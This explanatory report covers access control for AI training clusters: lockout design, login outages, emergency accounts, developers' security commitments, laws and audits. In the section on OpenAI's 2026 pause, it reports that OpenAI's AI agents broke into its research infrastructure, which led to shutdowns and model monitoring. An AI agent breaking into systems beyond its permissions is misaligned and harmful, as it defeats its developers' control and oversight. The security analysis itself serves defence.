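Suppose a training run on 10,000 GPUs fails at 3 a.m. and the on-call engineer has to log in to restart it. Her evening session has expired, and an attacker has just locked her account. Each 15-minute lock wastes 2,500 GPU-hours, and the attacker can renew it indefinitely by entering ten wrong passwords every 15 minutes. To sabotage the run, an attacker could time the lockout to coincide with the failure.

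A scheme that recognises known devices would let a user in from her usual laptop, but it might not help if she were using a replacement. Okta's lock on unknown devices lasts at least two hours, and administrators can't lift it. She could unlock the account herself only if her company had already turned on self-service unlocking.

Lockout also makes help desk fraud easier, because an agent who sees that the engineer's account is locked is more likely to believe a caller who asks for a reset in her name.

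A service account can be locked out without an attack. For example, an administrator might change the account's password on 950 nodes but miss 50. A bug report for Samba, which lets other systems work with Windows networks, describes Windows retrying an old password eight times in one second. If the 50 nodes did the same, the account would receive 400 failed logins in a second, four times NIST's maximum. The 950 nodes with the right password would then be locked out too, and the training job could lose access to its data. Such a lockout is especially likely after a credential theft, when a team has to change passwords in a hurry.

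Microsoft's *Interactive logon* advises against low lockout thresholds partly because many applications retry wrong passwords excessively. Entra ID doesn't count repeats of the last three wrong passwords, and Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory software, doesn't count attempts with an account's previous two passwords. These exceptions barely help an attacker, since neither a password he has already tried nor one the owner has replaced will let him in.

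### Attacks that lockout does not stop

In *password spraying*, an attacker tries one common password on many accounts before trying the next. Each account records only an occasional failure, which the owner's next login may erase. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) cites an estimate that ten popular guesses per account would compromise about 1% of accounts. At a company with 3,000 employees that would be 30 accounts, and the attacker needs only one. The number should be lower if staff have to choose stronger passwords. OWASP acknowledges that its device scheme has no specific defence against spraying.

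A ban on common passwords is more effective. NIST requires one, and advises making the list of banned passwords long enough to cover the guesses an attacker is likely to make before reaching the limit on failed logins. MFA stops most attackers who still find a working password.

Blocki and Zhang propose counting popular guesses more heavily. Their system, DALock, adds up the estimated share of users who have chosen each wrong password and locks the account when the total exceeds a limit. An owner who tries several versions of a complicated password adds almost nothing to the total, but an attacker who tries two very common passwords may reach the limit. In one simulation, DALock reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.05% and unwanted lockouts on accounts that nobody was attacking to 0.08%. However, an attacker who wanted to lock someone out could do so with fewer guesses than if all guesses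 counted equally, as long as he chose popular ones.

A limit on failed logins does not stop an attacker who has a valid session token or API key, because using either one produces no failed logins. The intruder who stole a CircleCI engineer's session would not have triggered a lockout even if the limit had been one failure.

Security keys and certificates remove most of the need for lockout because nobody can practically guess their private keys. NIST requires a limit on failures for text-message and app codes shorter than 64 bits, but not for systems that check cryptographic signatures. An attacker making 100 guesses a second for a year would have about a one in six billion chance of guessing a random 64-bit secret, and the private keys in common use are much harder to guess.

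A security key's PIN can be short, so the number of wrong entries still needs a limit. NIST allows at most ten in a row before the key stops working. Since someone has to enter the PIN on the key or the device it is connected to, a stranger on the internet normally can't use up the attempts. But if the login page asks for a password before the key, the stranger can still lock the password by entering wrong ones.

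### A policy for a training cluster

NIST, Microsoft and Okta write their rules for organisations in general, so applying them to a training cluster requires inference. The calculations above suggest soft limits on passwords and hard limits on codes. Anyone can submit wrong passwords, so a permanent lock on password failures would let outsiders lock employees out. But a login system normally asks for a code only after it has accepted the password. A long series of wrong codes therefore suggests that someone has stolen the password, and the company should block the code method and replace the password anyway.

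Staff should log in with security keys. Where a service still requires a password, it seems best to impose growing delays on unknown devices and count failures from company laptops separately. Where it still accepts codes, allowing at most 20 wrong codes between resets by the team would limit an attacker's chance of guessing a valid code to 0.002%, or 0.006% if three codes are valid at once. New sessions and the owner's own logins should not reset this count, so the team would have to clear honest mistakes from time to time. Hason recommends emailing the owner about failed codes, because these alerts are rarer and more serious than alerts about wrong passwords.

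Administrators should have two security keys and no password or code to fall back on, so that an outsider has nothing to guess and can't lock the account with wrong guesses. The company can also restrict their login page to managed laptops. If logins to an administrator's account fail repeatedly, the security team should investigate instead of letting software disable the account, since the administrator may be needed to stop an attack.

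Service accounts should use the short-lived tokens or certificates described earlier, with no lockout. The login system should refuse and report a node that presents an expired token, while the other nodes carry on. If an old system still needs a password, the company can make that password long and random, accept it only from the cluster's own addresses, and slow down each failing node separately. As with signing keys, the old password can stay valid during a planned change but not after a theft. After a theft, the login system must not count repeated attempts to use the old password as failures.

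An emergency access account, kept for when normal login fails, should be exempt from lockout, or an attacker could lock it along with the other accounts. The exemption is safe only if nobody can guess the credential. AdminDroid, a vendor of administration tools, points out that Windows long exempted its built-in local administrator accounts but still accepted passwords for them, so attackers could guess without limit. Microsoft added a setting to close this gap in October 2022. An emergency account should therefore require a security key, and any login attempt, successful or not, should alert the security team immediately.

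## What do these controls cost when login fails or work must stop?

Access controls add checks that have to work before anyone can start a job, open a checkpoint or repair a server. When a check breaks, it locks out the account's owner as well as an attacker. Security can also delay research when nothing has broken. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 to strengthen its protections.

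### The login service as a single point of failure

A central identity provider lets a developer require security keys in one place and remove a departing employee's access to many systems at once. It is also a *single point of failure*, a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. The code repository, VPN, chat system and cluster's command-line tools may all rely on it for login.

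During a login outage, people who have already logged in can usually keep working until their session tokens expire. If sessions last 12 hours and staff log in at evenly spread times, a one-hour outage affects about 8% of them and a six-hour outage affects half. In practice, many people log in at the start of the working day, so a short outage at 9 a.m. could keep most of a team from working.

A researcher who wants to start a job usually needs other services too. Suppose she needs the identity provider, the VPN, the code repository, a secrets vault and the cluster's control interface. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available for

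0.999⁵ = 99.5%

of the time. In a 30-day month she would be unable to start work for about 3.6 hours, compared with 43 minutes if she needed only one service.

Real services often run on the same cloud, so their failures overlap. The overlap reduces the total time lost but makes backups less useful. Two independent login routes that each work 99.9% of the time would both be down for less than three seconds a month. If both relied on a database that also worked 99.9% of the time, both would be down for at least 43 minutes a month.

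The cost of idle chips is

number of GPUs × hourly price × hours lost × share of GPUs idle.

OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs in the training run behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle costs $300,000 an hour, or $1.08 million for 3.6 hours. A login outage normally costs much less because running jobs can continue. If a tenth of the GPUs were waiting for new jobs, those 3.6 hours would cost $108,000. The full hourly cost applies if a run using the whole cluster crashes during the outage and nobody can log in to restart it.

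### Outages at Microsoft and Facebook

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Details Cause of Recent Multi-Factor Authentication Outage* reports that Microsoft's MFA service failed for 14 hours on 19 November 2018. According to Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *What Happens When MFA Fails?* (2018), a software update the week before had introduced two faults that appeared only under heavy traffic, and Monday morning logins in Europe were the first to trigger them. One fault slowed the front-end servers' connection to their cache. The other made those servers restart, which set off an older fault in the back-end servers. Unfinished processes piled up on the back-end servers until they could handle no more requests, although Microsoft's monitoring still showed them as healthy.

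Administrators lost access too, since their accounts were more likely to require MFA. Those who could still log in turned MFA off so their colleagues could keep working. Until an administrator turned it back on, a stolen password would have been enough to log in to those colleagues' accounts.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began at about 15:39 UTC, according to Communications of the ACM, and Rappler reports that service began to return at around 21:20 UTC, 5 hours and 41 minutes later. A configuration change on the routers that link Facebook's data centres had disconnected the data centres from one another and from the internet. A source told Krebs on Security (2021) that the change also prevented employees, most of whom were working remotely, from reversing it. People inside the company's buildings couldn't use its internal tools because those relied on Facebook domain names that were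 offline. Engineers also had trouble getting into the data centres. The loss of tools and building access probably prolonged the outage, though the login system did not cause it.

A more recent failure affected time-limited access. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management service gives administrators a role for a set period when they ask for it. For almost ten and a half hours on 22 December 2025, some customers had trouble activating roles or approving requests, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). A configuration change had increased the work needed for each request, and the service ran out of database connections. Throttling didn't help because it was based on the number of requests, which was normal.

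Roles that administrators had activated earlier still expired on time, so people could lose permissions and be unable to renew them, although some requests succeeded when administrators tried again. A developer is therefore more exposed to this kind of failure if its engineers have no permanent permissions.

Programs lost access in February 2026 after an automated Microsoft security measure went wrong. It was meant to block anonymous access to storage accounts that didn't need it, but blocked it for some that did. Customers then had trouble starting virtual machines. When engineers restored access, the waiting operations resumed together and overwhelmed the service that issues tokens to programs in two US regions.

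Software kept retrying its failed requests, which added to the load. Microsoft expanded the service twice without success, then cut off all traffic, repaired the servers and let requests back in gradually. The token failure lasted about six hours. A training cluster could produce a similar surge if thousands of nodes retried at the same moment, so each node should wait a random time between attempts and lengthen the wait after each failure. After an outage in June 2025, Google promised to check that its own systems do this, according to a notice reposted by Ventrata.

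### How long should a credential last?

An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 made it harder for programs to renew temporary credentials before they expired. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a fault left other services unable to find the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many of them depend on. The service that issues temporary credentials had errors and delays during two periods of 88 minutes each.

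Servers that were already running stayed healthy. But some clusters in Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, had nodes whose credentials expired. Amazon's software tried to replace those nodes but couldn't, because new servers were failing to start. Amazon finished restoring the clusters more than 28 hours after the outage began, although the credential service had been impaired for less than three hours.

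A longer-lived credential would give a job more time to survive such an outage. If a credential lasts *L* hours and the job renews it after a fraction *r* of that time, the job can always survive a failure of the issuing service for at least

(1 − *r*) × *L* hours.

The worst case is a failure just before renewal. The table assumes that the job renews halfway through.

| Lifetime | Guaranteed survival | Average survival | Longest use by a thief |
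|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours |

A one-hour credential could not have lasted through either of Amazon's 88-minute periods if every renewal had failed. A 12-hour credential would have lasted through Microsoft's token failure with a few minutes to spare, even in the worst case, but a thief could also have used it for up to 12 hours.

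Renewing credentials earlier is an improvement with a smaller downside. A job that renews a one-hour credential after 10 minutes instead of 30 can keep running for at least 50 minutes if renewal fails, and a thief can still use a stolen copy for no more than an hour. The job makes three times as many requests, which the issuing service has to be able to handle. In the earlier Kubernetes example, the node replaced the token after 48 minutes, which guarantees only 12 minutes.

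Jobs can also depend less on the issuing service. A job that keeps its next batches of data and its latest checkpoint on the nodes' own disks can train through a short outage without contacting the main store. The developer can then use short-lived credentials for reading weights and give the job a longer-lived one that can only add new checkpoint files. A thief who copied the longer-lived credential could fill the store with junk but couldn't read anything from it.

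### Failing open and failing closed

A system *fails closed* if it refuses requests when it can't check them, and *fails open* if it lets them through. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes in which Cloudflare's products failed in both ways. A storage system that held login rules and user information had failed, partly because an outside cloud provider was down.

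Cloudflare's Access product, which companies use to control logins to their internal applications, failed closed. It refused every login that depended on a person's identity, but programs with service tokens or certificates could still connect. For Turnstile, which distinguishes human visitors from bots, Cloudflare turned off some checks so that visitors could get through. While those checks were off, an attacker could have reused a valid token.

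Failing open may be reasonable for a check that only manages load. In Google's outage of June 2025, a policy record with blank fields crashed the software that checks quotas, according to Google's report as quoted by Willison (2025). Google planned to handle such errors better and "if need be fail open", according to the notice from Ventrata. A customer who exceeds a quota for an hour does limited harm, but failing open is riskier for a weight store, because someone who can read weights for an hour might copy them all. An attacker who knew that the store failed open could try to crash its permission service to gain access.

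*Cached authorisation* is a compromise in which a system stores recent access decisions and relies on them while the permission service is down. Cloudflare applies a similar idea, which it calls "fail stale", to configuration. However, the system may continue to accept permissions that have been cancelled. If it stores decisions for four hours and the security team cancels a stolen credential just after an outage begins, the thief could keep using it for up to four hours. The team therefore needs a separate way to send cancellations to the most sensitive systems.

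A developer can choose a different rule for each action:

| Action while the permission service is down | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Continue a job that is already running | Allow |
| Save a new checkpoint in the run's own folder | Allow for a few hours under the last known decision |
| Restart a failed run from its latest checkpoint | Allow for the on-call team under the last known decision |
| Open or copy weights | Refuse |
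| Change anyone's permissions | Refuse, except through an emergency account |

### Emergency access accounts

Engineers often call emergency access "break glass" access. An emergency account needs a route into the systems that doesn't depend on the service it is meant to repair. In Cloudflare's June outage, the emergency override for disconnecting its VPN-like client didn't work because it relied on the storage system that had failed.

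Cloudflare had two more large outages in November and December 2025. In both, its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Only a handful of people had emergency access at the time, and it covered few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had set up backup authorisation for 18 important services and made emergency access more widely available. More than 200 employees practised using it in a drill on 7 April.

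Wider emergency access also creates risk. RAND is particularly concerned about emergency ("break-glass") access because it bypasses many other defences and can include all the relevant encryption keys. Some people with this access work in legal or other departments that are easier to attack. A developer can reduce this risk by letting many engineers repair systems in an emergency but letting very few read the weights.

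These cases suggest that a company with a training cluster could keep at least two emergency accounts, each with its own security key in a separate safe. The infrastructure team would hold the keys and the security team would hold the PINs, so nobody could log in alone. The accounts would have permission to repair the identity provider, change network settings and end other people's sessions, but not to open checkpoints.

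To use an account, the on-call engineer phones a security manager on a number from a printed list and explains what has failed. If the manager agrees, each team supplies its half of the login, and both record the time and the reason. An alert goes to the whole security team through a paging service that doesn't depend on the company's identity provider or chat system. After the emergency, the team reviews the log and replaces the key and PIN.

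The company should test the accounts at least every few months with normal login turned off, since a test that relies on the identity provider shows little about whether the accounts work without it. The drill should include getting into the building and the data centre, which Facebook's engineers struggled to do in 2021.

A password-only account is a poor backup for when normal login fails. In January 2026, some customers of Splunk, which supplies monitoring software, could not log in through Entra. Splunk's *SSO Authentication Issues with Azure Entra ID* (2026) recommended a local administrator account that could sign in with an email address and password. Office 365 for IT Pros also recommended an administrator account without MFA after the 2018 outage. A security key checked by a separate system would work during such an outage without relying on a password alone.

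### OpenAI's pause in 2026

Tightening security during an incident can stop far more work than a login outage does. On 20 July 2026, after finding that its AI agents had broken into its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran software containers for training. It later restored the service with more restrictions. It also paused work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume.

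As part of this response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause covered only some aspects of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

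OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI says the new requirements brought "great cost and delays" but has not published a total. Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks would have cost about $101 million at $3 per GPU-hour. The actual waste was probably much smaller, because OpenAI could use some of the chips for other work.

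OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for a second set of restrictions. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to require more secure environments for it. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. Together, these figures imply that the total allocation fell by about 2%.

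The restrictions therefore delayed particular projects more than they left chips idle. Teams may not have been able to switch the chips to other work after the first shutdown on 20 July, when reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment. Most Astra-class computing between then and 6 August went to testing the new protections.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model, including when the model attempts tasks during training. In a fixed group of 30,000 GPUs, 25,000 could run models and 5,000 would monitor them. At $3 per GPU-hour, those 5,000 would cost about $131 million a year. Monitoring would use 17% of the group's capacity at all times, while outages in the earlier five-service example took up 0.5% of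 the time.

Only part of this cost comes from access control. OpenAI reduced permanent privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, but it also isolated networks, strengthened the sandboxes in which models run code, and gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. The monitoring mostly covers dangerous behaviour by models rather than the use of stolen logins. A developer that wanted only stronger logins and narrower permissions would probably spend much less.

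### RAND's priority of security over availability

RAND calls for security to take strong priority over availability at SL5. For example, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network that holds the weights, even to diagnose a critical fault in a system customers were using. RAND also rules out alternative access to encryption keys and any means of recovering them. If the keys were lost, the developer would lose the weights they protected.

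This rule conflicts with ordinary emergency access, but a developer can apply both by separating the systems. An emergency account could restore the login service or the job scheduler without being able to decrypt weights. The isolated weight store would have no emergency account, and the developer would accept that it might stay offline until engineers repaired it by approved means.

The case for putting security first is that a developer can recover from an outage but can't recall stolen weights. At $300,000 an hour, a 14-hour outage of the whole 100,000-GPU cluster would cost $4.2 million, far less than the $78 million RAND cites as the reported training cost of GPT-4. But outages are much more likely than successful thefts by the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. If avoiding a 14-hour shutdown raised the chance of losing a $78 million model by 1 percentage point, the added expected loss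 would be only $780,000, so a company considering only its own finances would keep the cluster running. RAND's rule makes more sense if a theft could also harm national security, which is the threat SL5 addresses.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND thinks the restricted interfaces described earlier could ease much of the conflict over access to weights.

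Inconvenient controls also give people a reason to bypass them. A researcher who can't wait for an approval might save a long-lived key in a script, leave a session open overnight or copy a checkpoint to a less protected folder. In the 2018 MFA outage, administrators had to turn off MFA to keep people working. A slightly weaker control that everyone uses may protect more than a stricter one that many people bypass.

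In the earlier example, a researcher requesting a checkpoint waited 55 minutes for two approvals. If 200 researchers each made one such request a week, they would wait 183 hours a week in total, the working time of between four and five people, although most could do something else in the meantime. A failed run is more urgent, because leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for the same 55 minutes would cost $275,000.

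The developer could avoid that expense by giving the on-call engineer a standing permission to restart approved runs. The scheduler would load the latest checkpoint and run the same reviewed code without giving the engineer access to the weights. She would still need two approvals to read a checkpoint or change the code.

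## What do developers promise, what do laws require, and who checks?

Published security policies mix practices, commitments and aims. A developer that says it uses security keys is describing a practice, which it can change without breaking its word. If it says it will keep using them, it has made a commitment, and if it says it wants to introduce them, it has stated an aim.

### What five developers have promised

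Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. The policy's firmest security promise is to "maintain or improve on" the protections, called ASL-3, that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The policy adds that "specifics may change", so the promise covers the overall strength of the protections, not each control.

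Anthropic said in 2025 that, under those protections, the two-person rule for access to weights also requires a physical security key. Partners that host Anthropic's models must use MFA and equivalent access controls.

Despite these rules, the ASL-3 standard does not cover all insiders. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes anyone who has such access or can request it temporarily. The two-person rule makes theft harder for these excluded insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop them. The standard also excludes state programmes that specifically target the company.

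Anthropic recommends stronger security than it promises. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it says the whole industry probably needs security roughly in line with SL4 and internal controls that apply even to a company's chief executive. But it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about these recommendations. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

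Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic can still choose to delay a model, as it did on 30 November 2026, when it announced that its next one would be delayed by at least six weeks, partly to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not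 satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Anthropic sets out its aims in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. By 1 January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to check them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. By 1 July 2027, it wants to have made "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It has not published the full list, so outsiders will have to rely on Anthropic's own account of whether it succeeded.

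xAI (2026) makes fewer specific promises in its framework of 30 June. It commits to keeping a written "Security Goal" that names the attackers it defends against, including insiders and state-sponsored groups, and to reviewing the goal every year. This is a broader list than Anthropic's, but naming an attacker is not the same as being able to stop one. xAI describes its access controls in the present tense as least privilege, role-based permissions and regular reviews. It does not mention MFA or approval by more than one person. It does say that its security standards are based on NIST 800-171, a set of rules for government contractors that requires MFA, though not the phishing-resistant kind.

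OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have tied their main security promises to a model's capabilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" for models that reach its "High" capability threshold, from development onward. The word "appropriate" leaves the choice of controls to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses much of the vocabulary of European rules, has a separate chapter on security.

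Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, recommends protection from about SL2 to about SL4 on RAND's scale, depending on the model's capabilities. RAND's levels are more informative than the word "appropriate" because RAND lists measures for each one. Meta's 2025 framework limits access to a core research team when a model reaches the high-risk threshold, and to a small number of experts when it reaches the critical threshold. Both companies may have changed these terms since. By July 2026 all five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

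| Developer and date of wording | Access to weights | MFA | Approval by a second person | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Firm: protections at least as strong as in 2025 | Practice: security keys | Practice: needed for each request | Aim: monitor all critical development by January 2027 |
| xAI, June 2026 | Practice: least privilege and roles | Unstated, except through NIST 800-171 | Unstated | Firm: a written goal that covers them |
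| OpenAI, 2025 | Firm: "appropriate security controls" above a threshold | Left open by that duty | Left open by that duty; a practice in 2024 | Left open by that duty |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Recommendation: about SL2 to SL4 | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels, from SL3 |
| Meta, 2025 | Firm: a core team or fewer, above a threshold | No specific rule | No specific rule | Fewer people with access |

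A company may have a control even where the table lists no promise. Google, for example, has required security keys for all its staff since 2017, although its AI framework refers to logins only indirectly. The table shows the promises that each company could be criticised for abandoning.

### An industry baseline and a standard for SL5

The Frontier Model Forum has published a security baseline drawn from its members' documents and discussions with their security experts. Besides phishing-resistant MFA, the Forum recommends avoiding permanent credentials and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks. It also advises firms not to trust a connection just because it comes from inside their network, and to keep accurate records of every employee's credentials and permissions. A firm that followed this advice would have fewer of the weaknesses described in earlier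 sections. But the Forum presents the list as a starting point that "may not apply to all firms in all situations", and sets no deadline or test of compliance.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is much more demanding. It is a first draft of requirements for stopping attacks by the most capable states. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group whose technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. The draft is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what a developer would have to add or change.

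The standard places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connections. Its additions to access and identity control include the following:

- **Approvals.** Two authorised people have to approve sensitive operations on the weights or the keys that protect them. At least one must be a "custodian", a person in the highest of five vetting tiers. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone.
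- **Code.** Only tested and signed code runs inside an enclave. Researchers can't type commands there interactively, so a stolen login would not let a thief write and run a copying script.
- **Chips.** Each AI chip proves its identity with a key built into the hardware. Chips check one another before they exchange data, without trusting the server they are plugged into.
- **Staff.** Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The developer repeats background checks every 13 months for custodians and every 18 months for the lowest tier.

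The chip rule addresses a weakness of ordinary clusters, where an intruder with administrator rights on one server can often take over that server's identity. Under the standard, a data source could withhold data until the chip proved it was genuine and running approved firmware, so taking over the server would not be enough to impersonate the chip.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to guard against a hostile state. They suggest that developers may need government help, for example through classified contracts or new legal powers. They also give the limits of private vetting as one reason for a two-person rule.

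The draft targets 2028 or 2029 because it covers only measures that take years to prepare. Developers have to build shielded facilities, and chipmakers have to design the security features into a chip before manufacturing it. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to run at that level all the time.

That schedule may be too slow. The standard is mainly meant for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research, and Anthropic considers it plausible that its own systems could do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not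 yet focused on physical security for those environments.

### What the law demands

A law can require developers to use a particular control, or to publish a plan and follow it. The European Union is closer to the first approach, and American states have mostly chosen the second.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

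The Act does not define "adequate", but a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter promise to write a security goal, the source of xAI's term, and to adopt measures from an appendix. They must keep a register of every device and place that stores unreleased weights, and run background checks on people who could access those weights. They must also authorise each person and program that may access the weights, enforce this with MFA, and audit these authorisations at least every six months.

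A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code also leaves room for weak versions of a control, since it asks for MFA and a text-message code is a form of MFA. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but the Act's own duty applies whether or not a company signs.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. As quoted by METR, the law requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law does not require MFA, a second approver or any other specific control.

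The law does make a developer's published framework enforceable, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to word them vaguely. If a developer writes that everyone who can read its weights logs in with a security key, then lets one team use text-message codes, it has violated its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A rival that promised only "strong authentication" would probably not have violated its own framework, even if it let everyone use text-message codes.

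Anthropic keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the compliance plan it wrote for California's AI safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such a plan. The plan covers how Anthropic protects model weights. Because the two documents are separate, a change to the policy may have no legal effect in California if the plan stays the same.

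New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day and is similar, but also requires annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own framework, which the public can't tell from reading it.

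The states' fines are small for companies of this size. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for 3 hours and 20 minutes costs $1 million. A developer that considered only the fine might accept it to avoid the inconvenience of a strict control. Bad publicity, lawsuits and the loss of customers probably deter companies more.

The rules also differ on whether and how quickly a developer must report a theft. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But California counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer need not report a theft that hurts nobody under that law. Signatories of the EU Code promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of weights, within five days.

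METR tried to combine these demands in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the rules, but it suggests that one set of controls could satisfy most of them.

### How secure are developers now?

The best-known public estimate of developers' security levels comes from a May 2025 talk by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving firmly towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, and that some others seemed to be much further behind. She added that no company states its level publicly and that these estimates were her own impression.

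Thiergart has worked closely with developers' security teams, so her estimate deserves some weight, but she also campaigns for stronger security and did not publish a method. The estimate is also 18 months old. Developers have added controls since, and OpenAI tightened its research systems after the July 2026 intrusion. But attackers have gained much more capable AI tools, so a developer could have improved its controls without becoming harder to break into.

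Anthropic's documents, used as a rough check, fit Thiergart's estimate. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with significant access, but Anthropic's 2025 standard excludes them. Anthropic therefore claimed less than SL3 against insiders, although its other controls, such as the two-person rule and limits on outgoing data, are of the kind RAND recommends at SL3. This suggests that a single rating can be misleading, because one company may be at SL3 against outsiders and SL2 against insiders.

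The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent, but it grades companies' policies rather than their security. It found that the five developers' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

### What audits, tests and embedded assessors can show

Certifications are the most common outside check. Anthropic has several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and xAI also refers to SOC 2 Type 2 evaluations. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security risks. Neither certifies a RAND security level, and each applies only to the systems in its scope, which may be a customer product rather than a training cluster.

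Auditors also tend to work from samples. Suppose 5% of a developer's approvals for weight access lacked a second person's consent. An auditor who checked 25 requests at random would find no problem in

0.95²⁵ = 28%

of cases. With 60 requests, the chance of missing the problem falls to 5%. If all requests go through one system that keeps an unalterable log, software can check every one of them, and the auditor can concentrate on finding ways to reach the weights without making a request. Those are probably the greater danger.

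Penetration testers look for such routes by attacking the company with its permission. Anthropic hires them and also pays outside researchers who report flaws. A break-in proves that a weakness existed, but a failed attempt proves less, because the testers had limited time and usually agreed not to do some things a criminal would, such as threatening an employee. Companies seldom publish the results, so outsiders learn that a test took place but not how far the testers got.

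Reviewing a system before it is finished can be especially useful. Outside auditors examined Anthropic's first design for its ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic says they suggested important improvements, but it did not say what they found.

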